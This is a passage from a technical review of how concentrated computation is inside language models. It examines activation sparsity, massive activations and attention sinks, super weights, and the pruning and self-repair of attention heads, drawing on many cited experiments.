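This result and the overlap of more than 90 per cent in the PowerInfer study can both be true, because the two groups measured different things in different models. A neuron that fires on 60 per cent of tokens in every dataset will always be among the busiest, but it can still go without firing for long stretches of a single text. PowerInfer needs a predictor that estimates, for each token, which hot neurons will fire. An engineer can use stable averages over datasets to choose which neurons to load at the start, but those averages don't show that the network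 uses the same neurons throughout.

Estimates differ on how quickly the set of active neurons changes from token to token. In LLaMA-13B, Liu, Zhao and colleagues found a similarity of more than 90 per cent between the active neurons on adjacent tokens, falling to 70 per cent for tokens more than ten apart. Zhang, Song and colleagues found far less repetition in their 1.3-billion-weight models after setting the thresholds so that about 5 per cent of neurons were active. In layers of the ReLU² model where about 2 per cent of neurons were active, only about 5 per cent of a token's active neurons had also been active on the previous token, compared with about 30 per cent in layers where about 7 per cent were active. If neurons were active at random, these figures would be 2 and 7 per cent, so neurons in these layers repeat more than chance would predict, but most of the active set is new at each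 token.

The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. A similarity score that counts neurons silent on both tokens as matches will be high for any sparse network. If a random 10 per cent of neurons fired on each token, about 82 per cent of all neurons would match, nearly all of them because they were silent both times. The measure used by Zhang, Song and colleagues ignores shared silence, so it is better evidence about whether the same neurons recur.

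### Removing the busiest neurons

These frequencies don't measure how much the hot neurons matter. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues tested this by training a GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and deleting every neuron that fired on more than 20 per cent of tokens. Perplexity rose from 19.32 to 31.78. This corresponds to an increase of 0.50 in the loss (the logarithm of perplexity), a large drop in quality for a language model.

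Deleting the hot neurons still did much less damage than one would expect if the model depended mostly on them. When the researchers trained the same architecture from scratch on 1 per cent of the data, it reached a perplexity of 554. Deleting the hot neurons raised the loss by about 15 per cent of the gap between the original model and this poorly trained one. The comparison is rough, but the remaining neurons evidently kept most of what the model had learned.

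The damage was also easy to repair. After 500 steps of further training on 1 per cent of the data, perplexity was back to 19.86, and training on all the data did no better. The hot neurons may have done something simple that other neurons could take over, such as adding a nearly constant vector at every position, but the experiment can't confirm this. The researchers also didn't delete the same number of rarely firing neurons as a control, so the experiment doesn't show that a hot neuron matters more than an average one.

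### How many neurons newer models need for each token

Research on newer models has mostly moved from counting hot neurons to measuring how many neurons a model can do without on each token. Szatkowski and colleagues measured this in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, model families released in 2024 and 2025. They used a top-p rule, which keeps only the smallest set of neurons in each MLP block that holds a fraction p of a token's total absolute activation. Lowering p removes more neurons and eventually makes the model's answers worse. They define critical sparsity as the largest share of activations they can zero while the model keeps at least 99 per cent of its original accuracy, averaged over nine question-answering and language tasks.

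| Model | Critical sparsity, base version | Critical sparsity, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 47% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61% | 60% |
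| Qwen 2.5 14B | 72% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66% | 69% |

An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow users' requests. The figures are for the full SwiGLU-style activation, the product of the two numbers described earlier. When the researchers zeroed the gate values alone, before the multiplication, the base version of Gemma 3 27B reached only 53 per cent.

Critical sparsity also varies by task. The model LLaDA-8B fills in a whole text over many steps instead of writing it word by word. Its critical sparsity ranged from 51 per cent on WinoGrande, which tests what ambiguous words refer to, to 83 per cent on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge. Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one dataset may not suit another.

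These results are strong evidence of per-input sparsity, but they leave almost entirely open whether a small share of neurons accounts for most of the use across inputs. If Gemma 3 27B used the same 26 per cent of its neurons on every token, about 21 per cent of its neurons would account for 80 per cent of the uses, compared with 80 per cent of its neurons if it used them all equally often. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to count how often each neuron is selected over a large and varied body of text.

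Szatkowski and colleagues came closest to this with LLaDA. As the model revised its answers to programming problems, they compared the neurons selected at each step with those selected at the first, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. This overlap fell quickly, although the number of selected neurons hardly changed. Even consecutive steps differed too much to reuse the same selection, except perhaps in the earliest layers. LLaDA has the same design as Llama 3 8B but produces text differently, so its selected neurons may change more or less than those of an ordinary model.

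*Prox*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, found that most models need only 30 per cent of their neurons per token. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, it found that activations peaked sharply around zero, and it compared their distribution to a Laplace distribution. A Laplace distribution falls off exponentially, so its tail is much thinner than that of a power law. If the distribution were exactly Laplace, the largest 20 per cent of activations would account for 52 per cent of the total magnitude, and the largest 30 per cent for 66 per cent. A model can therefore need only a minority of its neurons for a given token without a few of them dominating.

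Neurons with small activations may not always be safe to drop. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, found almost no neurons with an output of exactly zero in Llama 3 or in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. When they switched off the neurons with the smallest outputs, OPT-6.7B lost less than 5 per cent of its accuracy on PIQA with over 60 per cent of neurons off, but Llama-3-8B and Phi-2 lost a great deal with fewer than 20 per cent off.

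They did better by ranking neurons on their estimated causal effect. They roughly estimated the effect of removing a neuron by multiplying its output by the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's output changes as the neuron's output changes. This estimate is less accurate when many neurons are removed at once, because removing one changes the effect of others, so they corrected for this. With the corrected score, they could switch off up to 70 per cent of the neurons and lose less than 5 per cent of accuracy.

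Song, Yin and colleagues' result for small activations is hard to reconcile with the *Prox* results or with the 52 per cent critical sparsity of Llama 3.1 8B, which was measured on tasks that include PIQA. One possible reason is that they apply sparsity to attention as well as MLP blocks, while the other two studies don't. Those two studies are probably the better guide to MLP neurons because they cover many more models. The gain from using gradients still shows that the most active neurons aren't always the most important. But this method also selects neurons afresh for each input, so it doesn't identify a fixed set that matters for every input.

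### Activation function, size and layer

The activation function has the clearest effect on how many neurons fire. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) trained matched pairs of models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, one in each pair using ReLU and the other SiLU (also called Swish). They counted a neuron as inactive if its output was below a threshold, and raised the threshold until ignoring inactive neurons increased perplexity by 1 per cent. The ReLU models always had fewer active neurons and scored similarly on standard tests.

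The two kinds of model also moved in opposite directions during training. If D is the amount of training data, the fraction of active neurons A followed these curves:

ReLU: A(D) = exp(b − cD^α) + A₀

SiLU: A(D) = A₀ − c / D^α

The constants b, c, α and A₀ differ from model to model. As D increases, the fraction falls towards A₀ in a ReLU model and rises towards A₀ in a SiLU model. The power law in the SiLU curve relates sparsity to the amount of data and does not describe how activity is distributed among neurons. Luo and colleagues then trained a ReLU model with 2.4 billion weights on nearly 800 billion tokens, which reached a sparsity of 93.5 per cent.

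Developers can also make an existing model sparser. *ProSparse* (2024) describes replacing Swish with ReLU in LLaMA2 and training the model further with a gradually increasing penalty on activity. Sparsity reached 89.3 per cent in the 7-billion-weight version and 88.8 per cent in the 13-billion-weight version, with performance comparable to the originals. Since the same model family can be sparse or fairly dense with similar ability, the task doesn't determine how many neurons fire. Low sparsity rules out a small hot set, but high sparsity doesn't guarantee one.

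The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are sparser. Voita and colleagues found more dead neurons and less frequent firing in larger OPT models. Critical sparsity rises steadily with size in Gemma 3 and Llama 3, but not in Qwen 2.5, where it is higher in the 3B model than in the 32B one. Zhang, Song and colleagues compared LLaMA-2 models from 7 to 70 billion weights and found that the ReGLU versions became sparser with size while the SwiGLU versions stayed about the same. In the models that Luo and colleagues trained, sparsity approached nearly the same level at every size, though the smaller models approached it sooner.

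Differences in method may account for some of this. Luo and colleagues kept the shape and training of their models similar, while commercial families change width, depth and data from one size to the next. They found that shape alone affects sparsity, with deeper and narrower models being sparser up to a point. Critical sparsity also depends on test accuracy, and a large model that answers easy questions by a wide margin can lose more neurons before any answer changes. Szatkowski and colleagues found that models tended to tolerate more sparsity on tasks where they were more accurate, though not consistently.

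They also found that larger models' activations had a lower effective rank relative to the number of neurons. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the activations take up across many inputs. This result covers more than one token at a time, but each direction can involve thousands of neurons, so a low rank doesn't imply that few neurons are in use.

Layers differ widely, but the pattern varies between models. In OPT, few neurons fire in the early layers, and the later layers have no dead neurons. In LLaDA, the earliest and latest layers can lose the most activations and the middle ones the fewest. In the 1.3-billion-weight ReGLU model that Zhang, Song and colleagues trained, the share of active neurons ranged from 1 to 9 per cent depending on the layer.

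## Do the largest activations and weights do the most work?

A few numbers inside a language model are thousands of times larger than the rest, and setting them to zero can destroy the model's ability to predict text. But their size doesn't mean they account for most of the model's computation, because researchers can fix the same numbers at constant values without harming the model, and models that never develop them predict text just as well.

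### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls an activation massive if it is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. In the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, each short sentence tested produced about 40,000 activations per layer, one for every coordinate of every token, and at most four of them were massive. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. In Mixtral-8x7B the largest was 7,100 and the median 0.3, and some activations in LLaMA2-70B exceeded 15,000.

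Activation mass is extremely concentrated in LLaMA2-7B. The published magnitudes imply that the four largest values hold between 17 and 44 per cent of the total.

Massive activations appear in fixed places. In LLaMA2-7B they always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. They emerge after the second layer, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. The largest activation varies little with the text, averaging 2,557 over 100 texts with a standard deviation of 141.

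Outlier dimensions were discovered earlier and differ from massive activations. They are coordinates with moderately large values on many tokens. By a common definition, the values must exceed 6 in more than a quarter of layers and on more than 6 per cent of tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 such coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them held massive activations.

Large values in the residual stream line up with single coordinates, which is odd because the stream's arithmetic treats those directions the same as any others. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites earlier research that attributes the alignment to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

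### How an early layer writes the large value

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out the steps in Llama and Qwen models. Each block in these models first rescales its input vector to a fixed length, an operation called RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = √d × x / ‖x‖

Here d is the number of coordinates and ‖x‖ is the length of the vector. A SwiGLU block then multiplies two weighted sums of the rescaled vector for each neuron. On the tokens that develop massive activations, the Swish function leaves its input almost unchanged, so each output of the block is a sum of products of input coordinates. For a few output coordinates, a single direction s dominates that sum:

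output ≈ λ (s · x)²

The constant λ is very large for these coordinates. Doubling a token's component along s quadruples the output. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they become large together and in fixed ratios. Most tokens have almost no component along s.

The first token nearly always develops massive activations. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so every head attends only to the token itself, and the attention block applies the same linear map whatever the text. That map turns the vector towards s. When the researchers put each token of the vocabulary in first position, more than 98 per cent developed massive activations in each of the seven models. Full stops and line breaks also turn towards s, because many early heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself.

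The values that later blocks add to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the large value persists until one or more of the last blocks add a value of similar size and opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also finds, across several model families, that massive activations begin in one layer, and attributes them to the normalisation and MLP weights together. SwiGLU makes the growth sudden, but massive activations can form without it. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with linear layers or extra attention layers in place of SwiGLU, the largest activations still reached about 650, compared with 3,818 in the standard model.

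### Why attention collects on the first token

Normalisation turns the large value into a near-constant. RMSNorm rescales a vector to length √d, which is 64 for the 4,096-coordinate vectors of LLaMA2-7B. If the first token's two massive activations are 2,557 and −1,507, its vector has a length of about 2,968. RMSNorm reduces the two activations to 55 and −32, and an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 to 0.004, which leaves almost nothing to distinguish this token from another. Doubling the massive activations would make little difference, because it would also roughly double the vector's length.

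An attention head scores each position by comparing a vector computed there, the key, with a vector computed at the current position, the query. A function called softmax then turns the scores into proportions:

proportion for position i = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

A head's attention proportions always add up to 1, so it must attend to something even when no earlier token is useful. But the first token's key is nearly the same in every text, and training can shape the queries so that this key gets a high score by default. If the first token scores 8 points higher than each of 999 other tokens, it receives 75 per cent of the attention. The head then mostly copies a vector that Sun, Chen and colleagues found to be nearly identical at every position and similar across texts, so in effect it adds a constant instead of information from the text. Researchers call a token that collects attention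 in this way an attention sink.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that a standard model with 15 billion weights placed an average of 46.7 per cent of its attention on the first token across its layers, and 83 per cent in one layer.

Sinks may be useful because they limit how much information passes between tokens. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks and massive activations together prevent too much mixing. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that heads with sinks otherwise attend mainly to nearby tokens, and suggest that the sink helps them ignore distant ones. To test this, they calculated the training loss only at positions beyond the first 1,024 tokens. The share of heads with a strong sink fell from 46 to 13 per cent, which supports the link between sinks and short-range prediction.

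### Removing a value and fixing it

Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.47 to infinity in LLaMA2-7B and from 4.88 to 5,729 in LLaMA2-13B. LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent. When they instead zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, performance did not drop.

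They then set the massive activations to their averages over 100 texts. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity stayed at 5.47 and its accuracy changed by 0.01 percentage points. Neuron A in the invented example behaves the same way.

The collapse isn't evidence that these coordinates compute much, because a value that can be constant doesn't carry information about the input. Later layers have adapted to this fixed value, so removing it disrupts all of them at once. Without the massive activations, the first token's key would probably stop outscoring the others, and attention heads that had been adding a constant would start copying irrelevant information from the text.

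### Super weights

A massive activation can depend on a single weight. Mengxia Yu and colleagues traced these activations to individual entries of W₂, which they called super weights. Each connects one neuron to one coordinate of the residual stream. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set these super weights to zero in five models and measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions where guessing gets about 25 per cent right.

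| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinity | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinity | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Zeroing the two largest weights in the W₂ matrices of five other models barely changed perplexity or accuracy, so size alone doesn't identify a critical weight. Removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B was harmless, even though their magnitudes were about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

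This experiment is weak evidence for Subramanian and colleagues' conclusion that super weights aren't universal. Yu and colleagues found their weights by looking for activation spikes, while the search in the other five models used only magnitude. Llama 3 8B collapsed and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B did not, which suggests that the search may have missed the critical weights.

Training only the super weights also works poorly. When the researchers trained only 4,096 super-weight positions in OLMo-1B, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to 26.3 per cent. Training the same number of random positions in the same matrices raised it to 64.2 per cent, although they ran this comparison only once. The result fits the idea of a fixed reference that must stay constant for the rest of the network to work.

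### A handful of critical "neurons"

Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the smallest set of activations whose removal ruins a model. They added random noise to a 30-token passage 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They then set units to zero one after another, starting with the top-ranked, until perplexity on the passage was ten times higher. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, this took 3 to 45 units.

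Zeroing three units in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity on WikiText-103 from 10.23 to about 22,400. Zeroing three units in Gemma-7B raised it from 9.98 to 6 × 10²¹. The paper's abstract attributes this increase of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-weight model, but the detailed results list it under Gemma-7B. Zeroing 45 units in Qwen2.5-32B had a much smaller effect, raising perplexity from 7.40 to 101.

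Three of the largest models scored zero on all seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. Two of the tests were multiple-choice, so zero is worse than guessing. The scoring counted incoherent or wrongly formatted responses as failures, so the zeros confirm that the models stopped writing coherent text but are weak evidence of which abilities depend on the removed units.

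Most of these units aren't neurons in the sense used here. Qin and colleagues count more than 1.1 billion in a 72-billion-weight model, but the MLP blocks of Qwen2.5-72B have about 2.4 million hidden-layer coordinates. The critical units are mostly outputs of W₂, the values that an MLP block adds to the residual stream.

Many of these units probably have massive activations. They lie mainly in the outer layers, where massive activations begin and end, and the search found the same units whatever the text. However, zeroing up to 1,000 units with the largest activations raised perplexity only modestly, which fits less well with this view. A ranking based on averages over tokens could miss a value that is huge on only one token, but it is unclear whether this explains the result.

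Perplexity stayed nearly normal while the researchers zeroed the first few critical units, then jumped once they had zeroed all of them. They interpret these units as a tightly coupled circuit. The same jump could occur if several units supplied the same reference, because the reference would remain until all of them were zeroed. The main experiments only set activations to zero, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Replacing each unit's activation with its average would be a better test.

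### Models without sinks or massive activations

If massive activations and sinks were essential to predicting text, models trained without them would do worse. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training models with 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the setup at a time.

| Change to the standard setup | Perplexity | Heads with a strong sink | Largest activation |
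|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Normalise each block's output as well as its input | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| Normalise outputs, and only the queries and keys on input | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| Replace normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Add a gate to each attention head | 10.1 | 6% | 186 |
| Calculate the loss only beyond the first 1,024 tokens | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |
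| Remove weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights | 10.4 | 34% | 12,275 |

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together, but neither requires the other. Changing the normalisation removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks. Restricting the loss to later positions removed most of the sinks but made the largest activations ten times larger. Removing weight decay tripled the largest activation and made predictions slightly worse, so a larger activation isn't a sign of more useful computation.

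Gates on attention heads greatly reduce both attention sinks and very large activations. Qiu and colleagues multiplied each coordinate of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token. A head whose gates are near zero contributes almost nothing, so it doesn't need to direct its attention to a sink such as the first token. In their model with 15 billion weights, attention to the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. The gates added 201 million weights, but adding the same number as extra attention heads reduced perplexity only to 5.95.

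The gate has to respond to the current token. When it was the same for every input, 36 per cent of attention still went to the first token. Gating the vectors that heads copy, before the heads combine them, lowered the largest activation to 125 but left 30 per cent of attention on the first token. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a similar result, in which weakening the training signals to those vectors suppressed massive activations but not sinks.

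Changes to softmax also address the cause directly. One version adds 1 to the denominator:

proportion for position i = exp(scoreᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ))

If a head gives each of 1,000 tokens a score of −10, the proportions now add up to about 4 per cent instead of 100. Sun, Chen and colleagues tried a more flexible version in GPT-2, giving each head an extra key and an extra vector to copy, both learned in training and independent of the text. The model performed as well as the original and had no massive activations. This supports their view that massive activations store constants for which the usual design has no other place.

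Once trained, LLaMA2-7B can't work without the reference values its massive activations provide, but training can also produce an equally good model that never relies on such values.

### Large values elsewhere

Unlike the massive activations in the residual stream, some large values depend on the input. Jin, Mei and colleagues, in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, found concentrated large values in the queries and keys of various modern language models, but not in the vectors that attention heads copy. They report that these values are critical for interpreting knowledge supplied in the text.

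High attention is also an unreliable guide to causal effect. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained small transformers to sort elliptic curves, a type of equation studied in number theory, into two classes. Each curve was given as a list of 128 numbers. To measure the causal effect of a position in one of these models, Konda ran the model on a curve from one class and replaced the activations at that position with those from a curve in the other class. The effect was the fraction by which this replacement narrowed the gap between the model's outputs for the two curves.

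| Position in the list | Attention from one first-layer head | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10.1% | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 9.5% | 0.031 |
| 7 | 6.9% | 0.018 |
| 31 | below 1% | 0.034 |
| 47 | below 1% | 0.018 |

Position 11 received the most attention but wasn't among the ten positions with the largest effects, and position 31, which had the largest effect, received almost no attention. Attention was still a rough guide to effect, since the model attended more to prime-numbered positions and seven of the top ten were prime. All the effects were small. The attention figures come from a single head, so information from position 31 may have reached the output through another head.

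In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic made the most detailed comparison of size and usefulness. They studied a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million weights, and multiplied its matrices together to obtain about 331 million virtual weights. Each virtual weight gives the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another, where the units are tokens, positions, possible outputs and features extracted from the MLP block. The researchers estimated how much each virtual weight changed the output probabilities, which they called its effectiveness. For a sample of the virtual weights, they also measured helpfulness, which is how much the loss rose when they removed the weight.

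Helpful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range of magnitudes. For the token "IN", the largest virtual weight to an output raised the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse. Its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the token's most effective weights, because other paths usually outweighed it. The researchers attribute such weights to superposition. The connections share a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so training can't set each one independently.

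Effectiveness was a much better guide than magnitude to which virtual weights could be removed. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Choosing which weights to remove by magnitude instead raised the loss far more. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, and the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample.

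Turner and colleagues estimated from a random sample of 7,765 weights that 2.4 per cent of the virtual weights account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness. That is still about 8 million virtual weights, nearly three times the number of weights in the model itself.

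## Do a few attention heads and layers carry most of the effect?

On a single task, a few per cent of a model's attention heads often carry most of the effect. Removing the same number of heads chosen at random barely changes the result. There is much less evidence that the same heads matter most on all kinds of text. Measurements of individual heads are also unreliable because other parts of the network may compensate when a researcher removes one.

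### The pruning studies of 2019

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads from BERT, an early Google language model, and from a translation model by setting the heads' outputs to zero. The translation model has an encoder, which reads the English sentence, and a decoder, which writes the French one. They removed each of the encoder's 96 heads in turn and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. Only 8 removals changed the score significantly, and 4 of those raised it. The full model scored 36.05, and the most damaging removal lowered that by 0.53.

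These small changes don't add up to the effect of removing many heads. BLEU fell to about 30 when the researchers kept only 20 per cent of the encoder heads, yet the 96 published changes sum to +2.6, which would mean that the model translates better with no encoder heads.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" tested removing heads from across the whole model, starting with those that a gradient-based estimate ranked as having the least effect on the loss. The translation model could lose 20 per cent of its heads and BERT 40 per cent without noticeable harm, but quality dropped sharply after that, so most heads were needed. In a smaller translation model, the unevenness developed during training. Heads were about equally important in the first two passes through the data, but from the tenth pass onwards, removing up to 40 per cent of them lowered the score by only 10 to 15 per cent.

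Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed many more heads by letting the model adapt. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and trained an English–Russian model further with a penalty on open gates:

training objective = translation loss + λ × expected number of open gates

A larger λ closes more gates. With 10 of the 48 encoder heads left, the model lost only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, keeping 4 heads was enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

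The heads that survived pruning longest mostly had recognisable functions, such as attending to the adjacent word or linking a verb to its subject. But the encoder's weights continued to change during pruning, and some functions moved to the surviving heads. The experiment therefore shows how few heads an encoder needs after retraining, which may be far fewer than the original network used. Pruning a model to 26 of its 144 heads also worked better than training one from scratch with the same 26, scoring 28.90 against 28.41. The full model scored 29.6.

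Later accounts sometimes exaggerate these results. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits Michel and colleagues with removing 70 to 90 per cent of BERT's heads, although they reported 40 per cent. It also describes head importance as following a power law, but no one appears to have tested this with the standard procedure.

### Retrieval heads

Some heads specialise in copying information from earlier in the text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found them by hiding a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated document and asking the model about it. They counted a head as copying a needle token if the model wrote that token while the head was attending to it more than to any other token.

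retrieval score = needle tokens the head copies / tokens in the needle

The researchers averaged each head's score over about 600 tests in models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. Between 45 and 73 per cent of heads scored zero, and only 3 to 6 per cent scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. When the researchers masked the top 50 heads, about 5 per cent of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Masking 50 random heads lowered the scores much less.

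The same heads matter far less when a model doesn't have to retrieve information from earlier text. Masking them in Mistral-7B-Instruct hardly affected its answers to exam and mathematics questions when it answered directly, probably because it relied on stored knowledge. Its performance dropped significantly when it reasoned step by step, because it then had to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

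Only some retrieval heads are active in every context. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, twelve heads copied at least one token in every context tested, while weaker ones were active only in some. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that when the heads active at each step in Llama-3.1-8B were masked, other heads began to retrieve, including some of the 20 that scored highest on average, but accuracy still fell sharply. A fixed list of the best heads therefore misses some that a particular context needs.

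The share of heads classed as retrieval heads also depends on how researchers count them, how the model was trained and how wide its heads are. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) confirms that masking retrieval heads collapses recall while masking random heads does not, but the number of retrieval heads it finds changes with the threshold and the length of the text. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), further training raised the average number of retrieval heads from 4 to 7, and their share from 4.2 to 7.3 per cent. Models with heads four times as wide had about as many retrieval heads but fewer heads in total, so the share was higher. A figure such as 5 per cent therefore partly reflects how the designers divided the attention blocks into heads.

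### Scoring heads one at a time

In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) zeroed one attention head at a time and measured how much the loss rose on reasoning problems. The problems covered school mathematics, science and questions that require several facts.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small group of heads had far larger effects than the rest. They were mainly in layers 11 to 14 and near the start and end of the network, while most heads in layers 15 to 27 had almost no effect. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the most important heads were in the first six layers, and heads' effects were more even after that. In each model, fewer than 20 per cent of the 1,024 heads had high scores, but that could still be as many as 200 heads.

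The scores helped the researchers choose which weights to remove. After they removed 20 per cent of Llama 3's weights, protecting those in high-scoring heads, the model answered 70.8 per cent of the science questions correctly. It got 43.9 per cent right when they used Wanda, a standard method that ranks weights by their size and the activations they multiply. But Wanda did better on the mathematics problems, and the two methods were about equal in Mistral.

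### Why single removals mislead

Measuring heads one at a time can misstate how concentrated the effect is. In an invented example, heads A and B each write 1 to the residual stream when they find the right answer. A later MLP block caps their sum at 1, multiplies it by 10 and adds the result to the right answer's score. Removing either head alone leaves the score at 10, but removing both lowers it to 0.

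If a third head, C, contributes 2 points directly, it accounts for the whole effect measured by single removals, so the network appears to depend on one head. A fairer method removes the heads in every possible order and averages the points lost when each head is removed. This gives A and B 5 points each and C 2, so C's share drops from 100 to 17 per cent. Single removals can also hide a dominant head. If A normally produces the whole effect and B takes over only when A is missing, removing A loses no points.

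*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three heads in GPT-2 small that help to predict "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John" by 2.57, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals combined.

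Removing heads one at a time barely distinguished the backup heads from the others. When the researchers ranked heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, a random backup head outranked a random other head 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When they instead ranked heads by how much that effect grew after the three main heads were removed, the figure rose to 94 per cent.

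Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports it after whole attention layers were removed from a language model with 7 billion weights. In one example, removing layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the predicted word. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower that word's score, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the backups. The compensation was partial, and removing a layer still lowered the predicted word's score on average.

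Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from Pythia-1B, a small research model, on a million tokens of its training data. For each head they calculated

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. This repair occurred for many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

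Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from normalisation alone. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final rescaling to a fixed length magnifies everything else. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a score of 10.5 and removing it shortens the stream by 2 per cent. Rescaling then raises the remaining 10 to 10.2, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 0.5, even though no other head has compensated for the loss.

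Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on during self-repair. They studied true-or-false questions in four models and varied the strength λ of the signal from one or two important neurons. A setting of 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. They found that a later part's contribution to the right answer followed a straight line:

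contribution = own + γλ

With own = 0.3 and γ = −0.4, a part normally contributes −0.1, which works slightly against the right answer. When the signal disappears, the part contributes 0.3 and looks like a backup, even though the rule that determines its contribution hasn't changed.

Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted results at intermediate settings that the researchers had left out of the fit, although other smooth curves might too. On this account, the small effect of removing a part is partly genuine, because the later part was already cancelling some of the signal in the intact network, but removing one part at a time still can't show how much each part contributes.

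*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers one theoretical reason why so many heads can be removed. In its simplified model, a network needs about one head for each hidden feature of the data, and removing the rest causes little loss. The number of heads a real model needs would then depend partly on how varied its task is.

### Removing or replacing sets of heads

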